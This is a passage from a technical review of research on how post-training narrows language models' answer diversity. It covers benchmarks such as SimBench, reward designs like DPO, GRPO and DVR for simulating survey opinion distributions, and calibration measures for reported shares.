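Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost their diversity at different points. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. Instruct's tuning started from the Think model that had just lost 62% of its diversity, and it regained some of that diversity.

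The RL-Zero models skipped the first two training stages and kept nearly all of their range of answers, so reinforcement learning on checkable tasks need not narrow that range much. Their training was also less effective, since they solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) also found that the effect of post-training depends on the training recipe. The study measured the share of questions on which all ten sampled answers fell into one group of similar wordings. For Zephyr, the share was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4% after preference tuning. It was only 0.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at the end of its training, but 28.5% for a tuned version of Qwen3 14B, compared with 1% for its base model.

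Instruction tuning can also increase or decrease diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more diverse than the target and others less, and that fine-tuning can bring both closer to it. The base model in Ziaei's trace was more diverse than the target.

All this limits what a before-and-after comparison can show. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a small loss at preference tuning may only mean that there was little left to lose. The data and the training method also usually change together, so comparing two checkpoints can't separate their effects. Isolating the effect of preference tuning would require running it on the same base model with and without the earlier stages, using the same data.

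A loss of diversity also doesn't show whose views have gone. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could keep producing varied text after dropping a viewpoint, or sound repetitive while still expressing every important one. The base model is only a starting point, because its spread of views comes from its training text, which nobody collected as a representative sample of the public.

### SimBench

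*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of base and tuned models. It combines 20 datasets of answers from people in more than 130 countries, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. It tests how well 45 models predict the distribution of a group's answers.

The score measures how much a model improves on an even split across the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / even split's distance),

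where both distances are total variation distances from the human answers. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. On the education question, where Pew's rounded figures are 54%, 33%, 8% and 5%, an even split is at a distance of 0.37. A report of 50/30/12/8 is at 0.07 and would score 81. Putting everything on the most common answer is at 0.46 and would score −24. (The benchmark itself divides by the even split's average distance over the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

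Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.9, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models generally did better, so current ones may well beat these scores. Tuned models with more than about 10 billion parameters beat their base versions, but smaller tuned models often did worse than theirs. The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored −21.

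Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions, grouping the questions by how divided people were. They measured division by entropy, scaled from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with broad agreement. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss beyond that. A 60/30/10 split has an entropy of 0.82, almost exactly where tuning stops helping.

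They also estimated that tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points by making the predicted distributions narrower. Its other effects raised the score by 6.46 points, which they think is probably due to better instruction following. By these estimates, tuning raises the score overall, but the harm is concentrated on the questions where representing disagreement matters most.

The researchers took token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to state the shares. This was a sensible way to get the best results from each, but the 6.46 points may include the benefit of changing the method, and the comparison doesn't show how tuning affected either readout on its own. It also doesn't measure sampled answers, where the collapse was worst in other experiments.

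The scoring may also exaggerate the pattern. Because the benchmark divides by a dataset average, a model that always gave an even split would score close to 100 on the most divided questions and far below 0 on questions where people agree. Base models whose probabilities lean towards an even split would therefore score lower than tuned models on consensus questions and higher on divided ones, even if their probabilities carried no information about the group. The positive scores of some base models show that their probabilities did carry such information, but part of their advantage on divided questions may just come from leaning towards an even split.

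Even the best models often did worse than an even split when predicting answers to questionnaires about Machiavellian attitudes and belief in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from simulating views that developers consider undesirable. Ziaei found that when GPT-4o was asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it answered "never" for every persona. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). Many people would not want a chatbot to endorse this view, but a simulated survey that leaves it out misrepresents opinion in Kenya. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so nobody outside the company can check whether post-training caused GPT-4o's uniform answers.

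### Reasoning models

RLVR has produced models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ni and colleagues compared such models with ordinary tuned models built on the same base models, asking both to estimate the share of annotators who would apply a label. On items where between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models' estimates were more accurate in 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, many of which annotators agreed about, the reasoning models were more accurate in 62% of comparisons.

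Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Telling the ordinary models to think step by step improved their stated shares in 70% of comparisons on the divided items. Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models were on average 0.015 to 0.053 further from the annotators' real share than these step-by-step models, depending on the dataset. On four of the five datasets, they were still closer than ordinary models that answered directly, so they gained something from reasoning, but less than the ordinary models did. When the prompt included examples, the reasoning models were less accurate than the direct answers on four of the five datasets.

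More reasoning did not fix this. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped did not significantly improve their results on divided items. In SimBench, allowing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5, and raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini increased its score by about one point.

Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases where DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, gave different predictions. In 85% of these cases, R1's response focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's response took account of people's different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has a definite answer, encourages R1's approach.

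That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The comparisons covered five model sizes, and only the largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning. The four smaller ones were distilled from it, meaning that DeepSeek trained them to imitate R1's written solutions. So in 40 of the 50 comparisons, the two models differed by a kind of instruction tuning. These results are consistent with the loss that Karouzos and colleagues found when Olmo 3 Think was trained on solutions from two other models, one of them DeepSeek-R1. They are much weaker evidence about the direct effects of reinforcement learning.

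### Do people prefer typical answers?

The human ratings used in preference tuning may themselves favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar text and to find text more believable when it is easy to process. If raters do the same, a model can learn to prefer conventional answers even when others are just as good.

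The paper models the reward for an answer as its real quality, u(i), plus a bonus for being likely under the base model:

reward = u(i) + α ln r₀(i),

where r₀(i) is the base model's probability of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (This α has nothing to do with the one used to blend weights.) Adding the usual KL penalty of strength β for leaving the base model gives the optimum

r(i) ∝ r₀(i)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(i)/β).

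If all the answers are equally good, the last factor cancels and only the power remains. For example, if the base model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6 and the tuned model gives the first answer 98% of the time. Even a weak bias can have a large effect if the penalty is small. As with a lower temperature, the order of the answers never changes, so the most likely answer is still the base model's, which need not be the answer that most people in a group would give.

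To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response with the higher likelihood under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. These values depend on the rating scale and on likelihoods averaged per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula to predict how far a particular model will collapse.

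However, the likelier of two equally correct responses may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to call it more helpful. Typicality bias can't explain a loss that occurs before preference tuning, as in Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 Think, but it may add to the narrowing in models such as OLMo-2, where preference tuning had a larger effect.

The collapse can be at least partly reversed without new training. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in creative writing, asking a tuned model for several responses with their probabilities recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity. This fits the finding that models can often state a distribution they can't sample from, though it is easier to check whether a set of stories is varied than whether it is accurate.

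### One answer that covers several

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training loses less than the diversity measures suggest. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, five responses from the chat model were about twice as similar to one another as five from the base model. But the chat model's responses were also much longer, averaging 412 words against the base model's 37.

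The base model usually answered either yes or no. The chat model more often presented both sides, and did so consistently. A single chat response tended to cover the useful points that the base model spread across several responses, and GPT-4 generally rated the content that the chat response left out as unhelpful. After post-training, the model was less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

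Prompting alone produced some of this change. When the researchers showed the base model three examples of good answers, its responses also became longer and more alike, and more of them covered both sides. This is another reason to keep the prompt fixed when comparing base and tuned models.

The chat model's answer is probably better than a random yes or no for someone who wants an overview of a debate. But like other Overton-style replies without figures, it doesn't show how many people hold each view. The model also can't give such an answer to a survey question that allows only one choice, which is the kind of question where Jang and colleagues and Ziaei found the narrowing.

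Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to test the claim that post-training reduces diversity mostly by removing errors. They measured how much of the drop in diversity remained when they compared only correct outputs. For one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost diversity had come from incorrect outputs. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for following formatting instructions. Nobody can make the same calculation for opinions, because an uncommon survey answer is not an error.

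## Experiments that train models on people's answers

Several research teams have trained models on survey answers, with objectives that range from matching one respondent to fitting the share of a group that chose each answer. These experiments test the effect of training on people's opinions, whereas the evidence that post-training can narrow a model's answers comes from mathematics and chat data. Training on group shares had roughly the effects the theory predicts, but rewarding models for matching individuals had less consistent effects.

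### Four objectives on one survey

Ziaei trained models on 15 questions from the World Values Survey and tested them on the six questions and 12 countries used in the Tulu 3 comparison. For each of 10,000 real answers, the model read a persona of about 60 words and answered at temperature 0.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer each respondent gave. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor one answer over another, in this case the respondent's own answer over one from someone who had answered differently. Two further runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One rewarded exact matches and penalized other answers more the further they were from the respondent's. The other rewarded each answer according to how common it was in the respondent's country.

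| Model and training | Exact matches | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, no survey training | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| with DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| with GRPO, accuracy reward | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| with GRPO, frequency reward | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Tulu 3 70B, no survey training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
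| with DPO | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Always each question's most common answer | 52.6% | – | 0 |
| Always each country's most common answer | 63.2% | – | 0 |

Tulu with DPO matched more people's answers than any other model in the study, but its own answers were half as spread out as people's. Its answers had 70% to 87% of the human spread in five Western countries, but 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Like GPT-4o, it answered "never" for every respondent on the question about wife-beating.

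The baseline that always gives each country's most common answer has an unfair advantage, because those answers come from the test data. DPO and supervised fine-tuning made the models more like this baseline, so their answers matched more often and varied less. Both methods still brought the pooled answers closer to the real ones, because many answers moved to a better place on the scale.

The remaining spread also partly misrepresented how people differ. Ziaei estimated that if a model gave each persona the average answer of the real people who fit it, the dispersion ratio would average only 0.31. About a tenth of the variance is therefore between personas, and the rest is among people with the same description. At T = 0, identical personas get identical answers, so all of the trained model's spread was between personas. In Great Britain, accurate differences between personas would have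 given a ratio of 0.35, but the model's ratio was 0.87. The model exaggerated the differences between types of Briton and left out the disagreement within each type, as happens when every group gives its most common answer. In Nigeria, its ratio was 0.11, below even the 0.31 that the personas supported, so it also missed real differences between types of Nigerian.

The mathematics of DPO helps to explain the lost spread. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds between two answers by

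(times the first beats the second / times it loses)^(1/β),

where β sets the strength of the tie to the starting model. Suppose that everyone in the 60/30/10 group has the same persona, and each rejected answer comes from a random person who answered differently. "Agree" then beats "neither" by 1.75 to 1. Ziaei used β = 0.05, so the ideal solution multiplies the odds by 1.75²⁰, or about 73,000. One pass through the data won't get that far, but it pushes the model in that direction.

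Supervised fine-tuning shouldn't have this effect. It uses the logarithmic score, which rewards a model most for matching the full distribution of answers for each persona. Ziaei argues that it pushes a model towards each persona's average answer, but that is true of squared error, not the logarithmic score. The supervised model's ratio of 0.68 is based only on its most likely answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities were right.

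### Two rewards and two attempted repairs

As predicted, the frequency reward, which was the same for every persona in a country, lowered the dispersion ratio to 0.21 overall and to 0 on the importance of family. But the model matched fewer than the 52.6% of people it would have matched by giving each question's most common answer. It could not learn from the training questions which answers would be most common on the test questions, so it often settled on a less common one.

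The accuracy reward changed almost nothing, which the theory does not predict. Ziaei suggests that similar respondents gave different answers, so the updates had no stable direction. That can explain slow progress, but with enough respondents the noise averages out and the average update still favours one answer. The 50,000 training examples may have been too few. The frequency run also used batches eight times as large, which makes updates less noisy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

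Ziaei then tried to restore the lost spread by raising the temperature of the two DPO models. Going from T = 0 to T = 1 changed only 3.7% of Tulu's answers, so it still gave its top answer about 96% of the time, and its dispersion ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The same change altered 7.1% of Qwen's answers and raised its ratio from 0.62 to 0.65. Neither model's Wasserstein distance improved. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1.

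The other attempt, called prior mixing, replaced a random 5% of Tulu's answers with answers from the Qwen model that had no survey training. On the 8,005 test answers that Ziaei had not used to choose the percentage, the dispersion ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51. Accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's dispersion ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

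Some of the recovered spread may just be error. Suppose a model always answers 1 on the ten-point question about wife-beating, and then 5% of its answers change to 7. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.3, about two thirds of the figure for real Nigerian respondents, even if none of them answered 7.

### Rewarding answers that a model gives too rarely

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, combined exact matches with a correction for answers that the model gives too often or too rarely. Subtracting the model's own probability, as in the Brier-based reward, corrects one prompt at a time. Their method, DVR, corrects the totals for whole demographic groups:

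1. The model reads a question and a respondent's profile, with details such as age, party and religion. It writes eight responses, each with reasoning and an answer.
2. The software updates a record of how often the model gives each answer for every group the respondent belongs to, such as women or Republicans. The new record is 80% the old one and 20% the latest answers.
3. The software picks one of these groups at random and rewards each answer by the group's real share minus the model's recorded share. For ordered answers it uses running totals, much as the ranked probability score does.
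4. Each answer earns 1 more point if it matches the respondent's, plus 0.1 if the response has the right format. GRPO then compares the eight totals.

Suppose Republicans split 60/30/10 on a question with unordered answers, while the model's record for them is 80/15/5. The group part of the reward is −0.20 for the first answer, +0.15 for the second and +0.05 for the third. If the respondent gave the first answer, that answer still earns a total reward of 0.80, while the second earns 0.15.

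Because the match reward is still there, training does not stop at the true shares. If everyone in the group has the same profile, answer i earns on average

p(i) + p(i) − f(i) = 2p(i) − f(i),

where f(i) is the model's recorded share. In the 60/30/10 group, this balances at 80/20/0. The first two answers then earn 0.4 each, and the third would earn only 0.2. That is closer to the truth than 100/0/0, but it still leaves out the smallest minority. (This ignores GRPO's rescaling and the KL penalty.) A larger weight on the group part would bring the balance closer to the true shares, but Ma and colleagues tested only equal weights.

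They trained Qwen3-4B on 174 OpinionQA questions. They tested it on new respondents to the same questions and on 65 unseen questions from another wave of the same panel. The table shows the share of exact matches and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over groups. The divergence uses natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.69.

| Training | Seen questions: matches | Seen: divergence | Unseen questions: matches | Unseen: divergence |
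|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 0.169 | 51.5% | 0.120 |
| Accuracy reward only | 51.6% | 0.104 | 53.5% | 0.103 |
| DVR | 52.4% | 0.068 | 53.1% | 0.088 |
| Fitting group shares directly | 47.2% | 0.008 | 45.9% | 0.031 |

Ma and colleagues' method lowered the divergence by 34.5% on seen questions and 14.6% on unseen ones, compared with the accuracy reward alone. The divergence fell in all three training runs. The differences in accuracy were small, about the size of the variation between runs. In theory, rewarding only matches should produce the most matches, so the accuracy-only model had probably not reached its optimum.

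Accuracy-only training also reduced divergence relative to the untrained model. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts only that the reward will make an accurate distribution worse. For the 60/30/10 group, a model that starts at 5/90/5 has a total variation distance of 0.60, and moving all the way to 100/0/0 lowers it to 0.40. Personas with different most common answers also keep some spread in the pooled results, and training lasted only one pass, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

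Both reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had been through a supervised warm-up on its own written reasoning, rather than from the untrained model. The researchers kept a warm-up example only if at least one of the model's four attempts had produced the respondent's answer, so views that the model rarely gave were underrepresented in the warm-up data.

Fitting the shares directly gave by far the lowest divergence, although a separate test suggests that the resulting model barely distinguished between demographic groups. It also matched fewer people, as expected of a model that samples its answers. Drawing answers at random from the overall shares for each seen question, ignoring demographics, would match 46.4% of people.

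Two features limit how well DVR can correct a model. First, a training batch rarely includes two people from the same group answering the same question, so the record depends on a few recent respondents. With a 20% weight on each update, the record is about as reliable as an average over nine people. Second, GRPO still provides no training signal when all eight answers are identical, even if the group's totals are badly wrong.

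### One model per person

An exact-match reward makes more sense when a model represents one person. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. The prompt gave only a nationality, so each model had to learn its subject's views from past answers. Each Swiss candidate had 48 answers, each American had 67 and each party had at least 646. The researchers first used supervised training on written arguments, then GRPO with rewards for matching the subject's answers and for the right format and length.

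The table shows accuracy on held-out questions for Magistral 24B, the largest model they tested.

| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past answers in the prompt, no training | 71.4% | 44.6% | 42.5% |
| Supervised training | 70.8% | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 68.4% | 72.1% | 62.3% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 73.9% | 75.1% | 62.3% |

Other figures in the paper imply that always giving the subject's most common answer would match roughly 60% of the Swiss and German answers. The trained models therefore learned more than a general tendency to say yes or no.

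The models were worst at predicting "neutral", an option for the Germans and Americans but not the Swiss. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was about 9 points lower for every 10-point increase in an American's share of neutral answers. Berdoz and colleagues point out that "neutral" is hard to learn because people choose it for many reasons, including uncertainty and reluctance to answer. The reward may add to the problem, because even an unsure model earns the most by answering "neutral" only when that is the most likely answer.

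An individual's modal answer is the one they are most likely to give. People sometimes change their answers from one day to the next, but a delegate in a yes-or-no vote can cast only one vote. If 60 delegates correctly vote yes and 40 correctly vote no, the totals still reflect the group's division, even though no delegate answers at random.

That depends on the training data containing enough information about each person. Suppose the data can't distinguish between 100 people, each of whom has a 60% chance of saying yes. "Yes" is the best guess for each of them, so their delegates vote 100 to 0. Matching people one at a time then produces the same collapse to the majority answer in the group.

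The Swiss models differed from the candidates they represented in a way that could also hide disagreement. Berdoz and colleagues placed every candidate in the 2023 election on a map with left–right and liberal–conservative axes. They then compared the positions of 18 candidates with those implied by their models' answers. On average, models of right-wing candidates were further left than the candidates themselves, while models of left-wing and centrist candidates were further right and more conservative.

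The researchers retrained the models on deliberately conservative arguments and got a similar drift, so they suspect that it came from the base model rather than the arguments. Random mistakes could explain part of the drift, but not an overall shift towards conservative positions. Reversing all of a candidate's answers moves that person to roughly the opposite point on the map. If a model got 30% of the held-out questions wrong at random, its position based on all the held-out questions would therefore be only about 40% as far from the centre as the candidate's.

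### Fitting the whole distribution

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trains models on group totals instead of individual respondents' answers. The training data pair 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners and Protestants. The model takes a question and the name of a group as input, and its probabilities for the answer letters are its prediction. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this prediction and the group's real answer shares, which amounts to using the logarithmic score.

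On OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data, training on people's answers lowered Llama 3 70B's average Wasserstein distance from 0.138, its score with the best prompt, to 0.094. Predicting an even split across the answer options scored 0.178, and random resamples of the human respondents scored 0.031. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Llama 2 7B improved nearly as much for groups it had not seen in training as for groups it had.

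More data helped, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the data gave the three smaller models about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times their full dataset to reach 0.07, which is still more than twice the human figure.

The researchers also trained the same base model on three different targets. One version learned only each group's most common answer, another learned from copies of each answer in proportion to its share, and a third learned the shares directly. Training on the most common answer did much worse than training on the shares, as the theory predicts. Training on copies also did worse than training on the shares, which is more surprising because those two targets have nearly the same ideal solution. Rounding the shares to whole numbers of copies does not explain the gap, so the cause may be how efficiently the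 model learned from each format.

Modular Pluralism, one of the baselines, shows that a model can get better at picking the most common answer without predicting the shares well. On OpinionQA, it picked wrongly 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting. But its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than predicting an even split would give.

A model can also learn distributions without anyone calculating the share of each answer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 90 tasks with varied outputs, including survey answers, poems and random numbers. Each training example describes a task and lists several outputs, often from the same person. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the earlier outputs. The training loss is the logarithmic score, calculated on one observed output at a time.

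They trained three base models and tested them on datasets from outside the training sources. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence on GlobalOpinionQA.

| Model | Base | Developer's instruction-tuned version | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Over seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. It also made the models easier to use, because they put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for the base models. The divergence scores don't reflect this benefit because they cover only the valid answers.

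The Spectrum-tuned models fit distributions without losing accuracy on individuals. When predicting a person's answer to a World Values Survey question after seeing examples of that person's other answers, they were right 42% to 44% of the time, compared with 39% to 41% for the instruction-tuned models. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy was also smaller, at most 0.017 compared with about 0.2 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models.

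Sorensen and colleagues then tested whether the data mattered or only the training method. They applied the same method to a smaller set of tasks that mostly have one right answer. The divergence, averaged over models and datasets, was 0.111, compared with 0.086 after training on the same number of Spectrum examples and 0.083 for the base models. So a loss that can preserve disagreement is not enough if the training data contain little of it.

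The damage from post-training also seems repairable. Spectrum Tuning reduced the average divergence of instruction-tuned models from 0.228 to 0.069, the same score it achieved when starting from base models. Suh and colleagues had less success with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which improved greatly after training on survey shares but remained clearly worse than the trained base model on the General Social Survey.

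### Training a model to state its confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested RLCR, a method that rewards a model for matching the correct answer and applies a Brier penalty to its stated confidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions with some of the evidence missing. With RLCR, the model answered 62.1% correctly, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.03. With the ordinary accuracy reward, it answered 63.0% correctly, and the gap was 0.37. On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the ordinary reward.

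The experiments covered facts, mathematics, science and common sense, but not opinions. Each response gives the model's confidence in only one answer, but a user could run the model many times and collect its confidence in different answers. These confidences summed to about 1 on the training task, as shares should, but often to more than 1 on other tasks.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to give several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. If the model lists K different answers, its reward is

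number of correct answers − (1/K) Σ (confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used three answers per question and compared the results with three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer.

On medical diagnosis, where several conditions can be plausible, the average number of correct answers per set rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but the accuracy of the top answer fell from 55% to 43%. Without the confidence part of the reward, it fell from 50% to 42%. The reward treats all the answers in a list alike, so the model isn't rewarded for putting the most likely one first. Asking for several answers may be enough to cause the drop, because the top-answer accuracy of the model trained on single answers without confidence also fell to 42% when the researchers asked it for three. On the other tasks, top-answer accuracy rose, from 17%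 to 19% on factual questions and from 27% to 48% on programming problems.

Puri and colleagues' reward would suit a survey question with fixed options, though they did not test it on opinions. If the model had to list every option, exactly one would match the respondent's answer, so the first part of the reward would always be 1. Only the Brier penalty would vary, and the model would do best on average by giving each option a confidence equal to the share of the group that chose it. On factual questions with missing evidence, the model's confidences tended to sum to 1 even when all its answers were likely to be wrong. On a survey question, they should sum to 1, because the options include every possible response.

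### How well the predictions held up

The best-supported prediction is that training with the logarithmic score moves a model towards the true distribution when the training data include varied answers. Suh et al., Ma et al. and Sorensen et al. each found this, in models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The prediction that a popularity reward causes majority collapse also held, but only in one run on one 9-billion-parameter model.

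The evidence on exact-match rewards is weaker. Ziaei's model barely changed, and Ma and colleagues' model started so far from people's real answers that training improved its distribution. Neither experiment tested the central prediction, that the reward would damage an already accurate distribution. To test it, researchers could take a model that Suh and colleagues trained on survey shares, reward it for exact matches, and keep measuring its divergence from people's answers until its own answers stop changing.

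The expected conflict between matching individuals and representing the group did not always appear. Ma and colleagues found it when they fitted the shares directly, but their combined reward improved the distribution with little or no loss of accuracy. Accuracy might still fall with longer training, since neither reinforcement learning model seems to have reached its optimum.

The opinion experiments with reinforcement learning used models of 4 to 24 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights. A larger model might have learned more about minority views, but it might also learn sooner which answer earns the most reward. Ziaei's results come from six questions in English, and the 95% interval for the most accurate model's dispersion ratio runs from 0.39 to 0.62. Ma and colleagues tested one model on one American survey panel. All these experiments used multiple-choice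 questions, so they don't show whether the same rewards would narrow the range of opinions in a model's free-text answers.

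## Tests of whether a reported distribution is accurate

A model can report a precise distribution that is wrong. Forecasters check stated probabilities for calibration, and opinion shares can be checked the same way. A model is calibrated if, across all the answers to which it assigns 30%, the average share of people who gave the answer is 30%, and the same holds for every other percentage it states.

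Calibration is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it perfectly without reading the questions. Suppose every question in a survey has four options and a model always assigns 25% to each. The real shares on each question sum to 100%, so they average 25% across the four options, which matches the model's estimate.

### Calibration, closeness and informativeness

The Brier score can be split into parts that show what is wrong with such a model. Let r be a stated share, and let c(r) be the average real share of all the answers to which the model gives r. For the "yes" answers in a set of yes/no questions, counting one term of the score per question,

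average penalty = average of (r − c(r))² − variance of c(r) + m(1 − m),

where m is the average real share of "yes". The first term is the calibration error. The second measures informativeness, or how well the model separates popular answers from unpopular ones. The last depends only on the survey. Forecasters call them reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

Suppose that 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of people say yes to four questions, so the last term is 0.25.

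| Model | Stated "yes" shares | Calibration error | Informativeness | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coarse | 20, 20, 80, 80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cautious | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| All on the modal answer | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| True shares | 10, 30, 70, 90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The coarse and cautious models are both 10 points off on every question. But the cautious model's errors are systematic, so changing its 20% to 10%, its 40% to 30% and so on would correct them all. No such rule can correct the coarse model, because it gives the same figure for a view that 10% hold and one that 30% hold.

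Calibration is a property of many answers, so researchers can't test it on one question. A model gives few answers exactly 30%, so they have to group nearby figures, such as everything from 25% to 35%.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) measures errors in the mean and standard deviation separately, alongside Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance is needed because a reported distribution can have the right mean and standard deviation and still be wrong. For example, on a five-point scale, splits of 0/50/0/50/0 and 12.5/0/75/0/12.5 percent have the same mean and standard deviation but no answers in common.

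### Confidence in the majority label

In AI research, "calibration" more often refers to a model's confidence in its own answers. About 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. When "right" means matching the annotators' majority label, this kind of calibration can conflict with calibration of opinion shares.

Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% disagree. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because that label is counted as correct. But as an estimate of the share of annotators who chose the label, 100% is 40 points too high and leaves out everyone who disagreed. Over many such items, a model that assigns 60% to the majority label each time matches the annotators' shares exactly, but 60% is much too low as its confidence in predicting the majority label,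 because that prediction is correct every time.

Ni and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their results with those of Yoon and others, who found that reasoning models are better at judging how confident to be in their own answers. A model could improve at this while getting worse at estimating how many people disagree.

Someone who only wants to find the contested items needs a different test. Ni and colleagues calculate p(1 − p) for each item, which is largest when annotators split evenly, and correlate the human values with the model's. Suppose 33% of annotators apply a label to one item and 40% to another. A model that estimates 40% and 33% is off by 7 points on average, and one that estimates 15% and 40% is off by 9. The second model has the larger error but correctly identifies the more contested item.

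One of their results looks like a real case of the even-split problem. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small text model, to predict what share of annotators would prefer one chatbot response over another. On the most divided items, its average error was 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best large language model. But on randomly chosen items, its estimates of disagreement had a correlation of only 0.003 with the annotators' real disagreement, compared with 0.230 for the best large model. The minority share on the divided items was always between a third and a half, so a model that always predicted 50% would be off by at most about 0.17. ModernBERT's scores are about what one would expect from a model that had learned little more than to predict an even split.

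### Good averages can hide group differences

Ma and colleagues included a baseline that ignored demographics and drew every respondent's answer from the overall shares for the question. On questions seen in training, it had the lowest divergence of any method they tested.

| Method | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shares for everyone | 0.0071 | −0.001 |
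| Fitting group shares directly | 0.0075 | 0.077 |
| DVR | 0.0679 | 0.329 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.1036 | 0.301 |
| No training | 0.1688 | 0.218 |

The last column gives what they call distinctive profile correlation. For every group, question and answer, they subtract the overall share from the group's share:

group difference = share in the group − share overall.

They do this once with the model's answers and once with people's, then calculate a single correlation between the two sets of differences. If 60% of the country and 75% of Republicans agree with a proposal, the human difference is +15 points. A model that gives 45% for the country and 60% for Republicans has exactly the right difference, even though both its shares are wrong. The untrained model was a less extreme case. Its answers partly reflected how groups differ but were far off on how many people hold each view.

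The baseline's divergence is so low because most groups answer much like the country as a whole, and because small gaps produce a divergence proportional to the square of the gap. A group that splits 60/40 when the country splits 50/50 has a divergence of only 0.005. An average over many groups therefore gives almost no information about whether a model can tell them apart.

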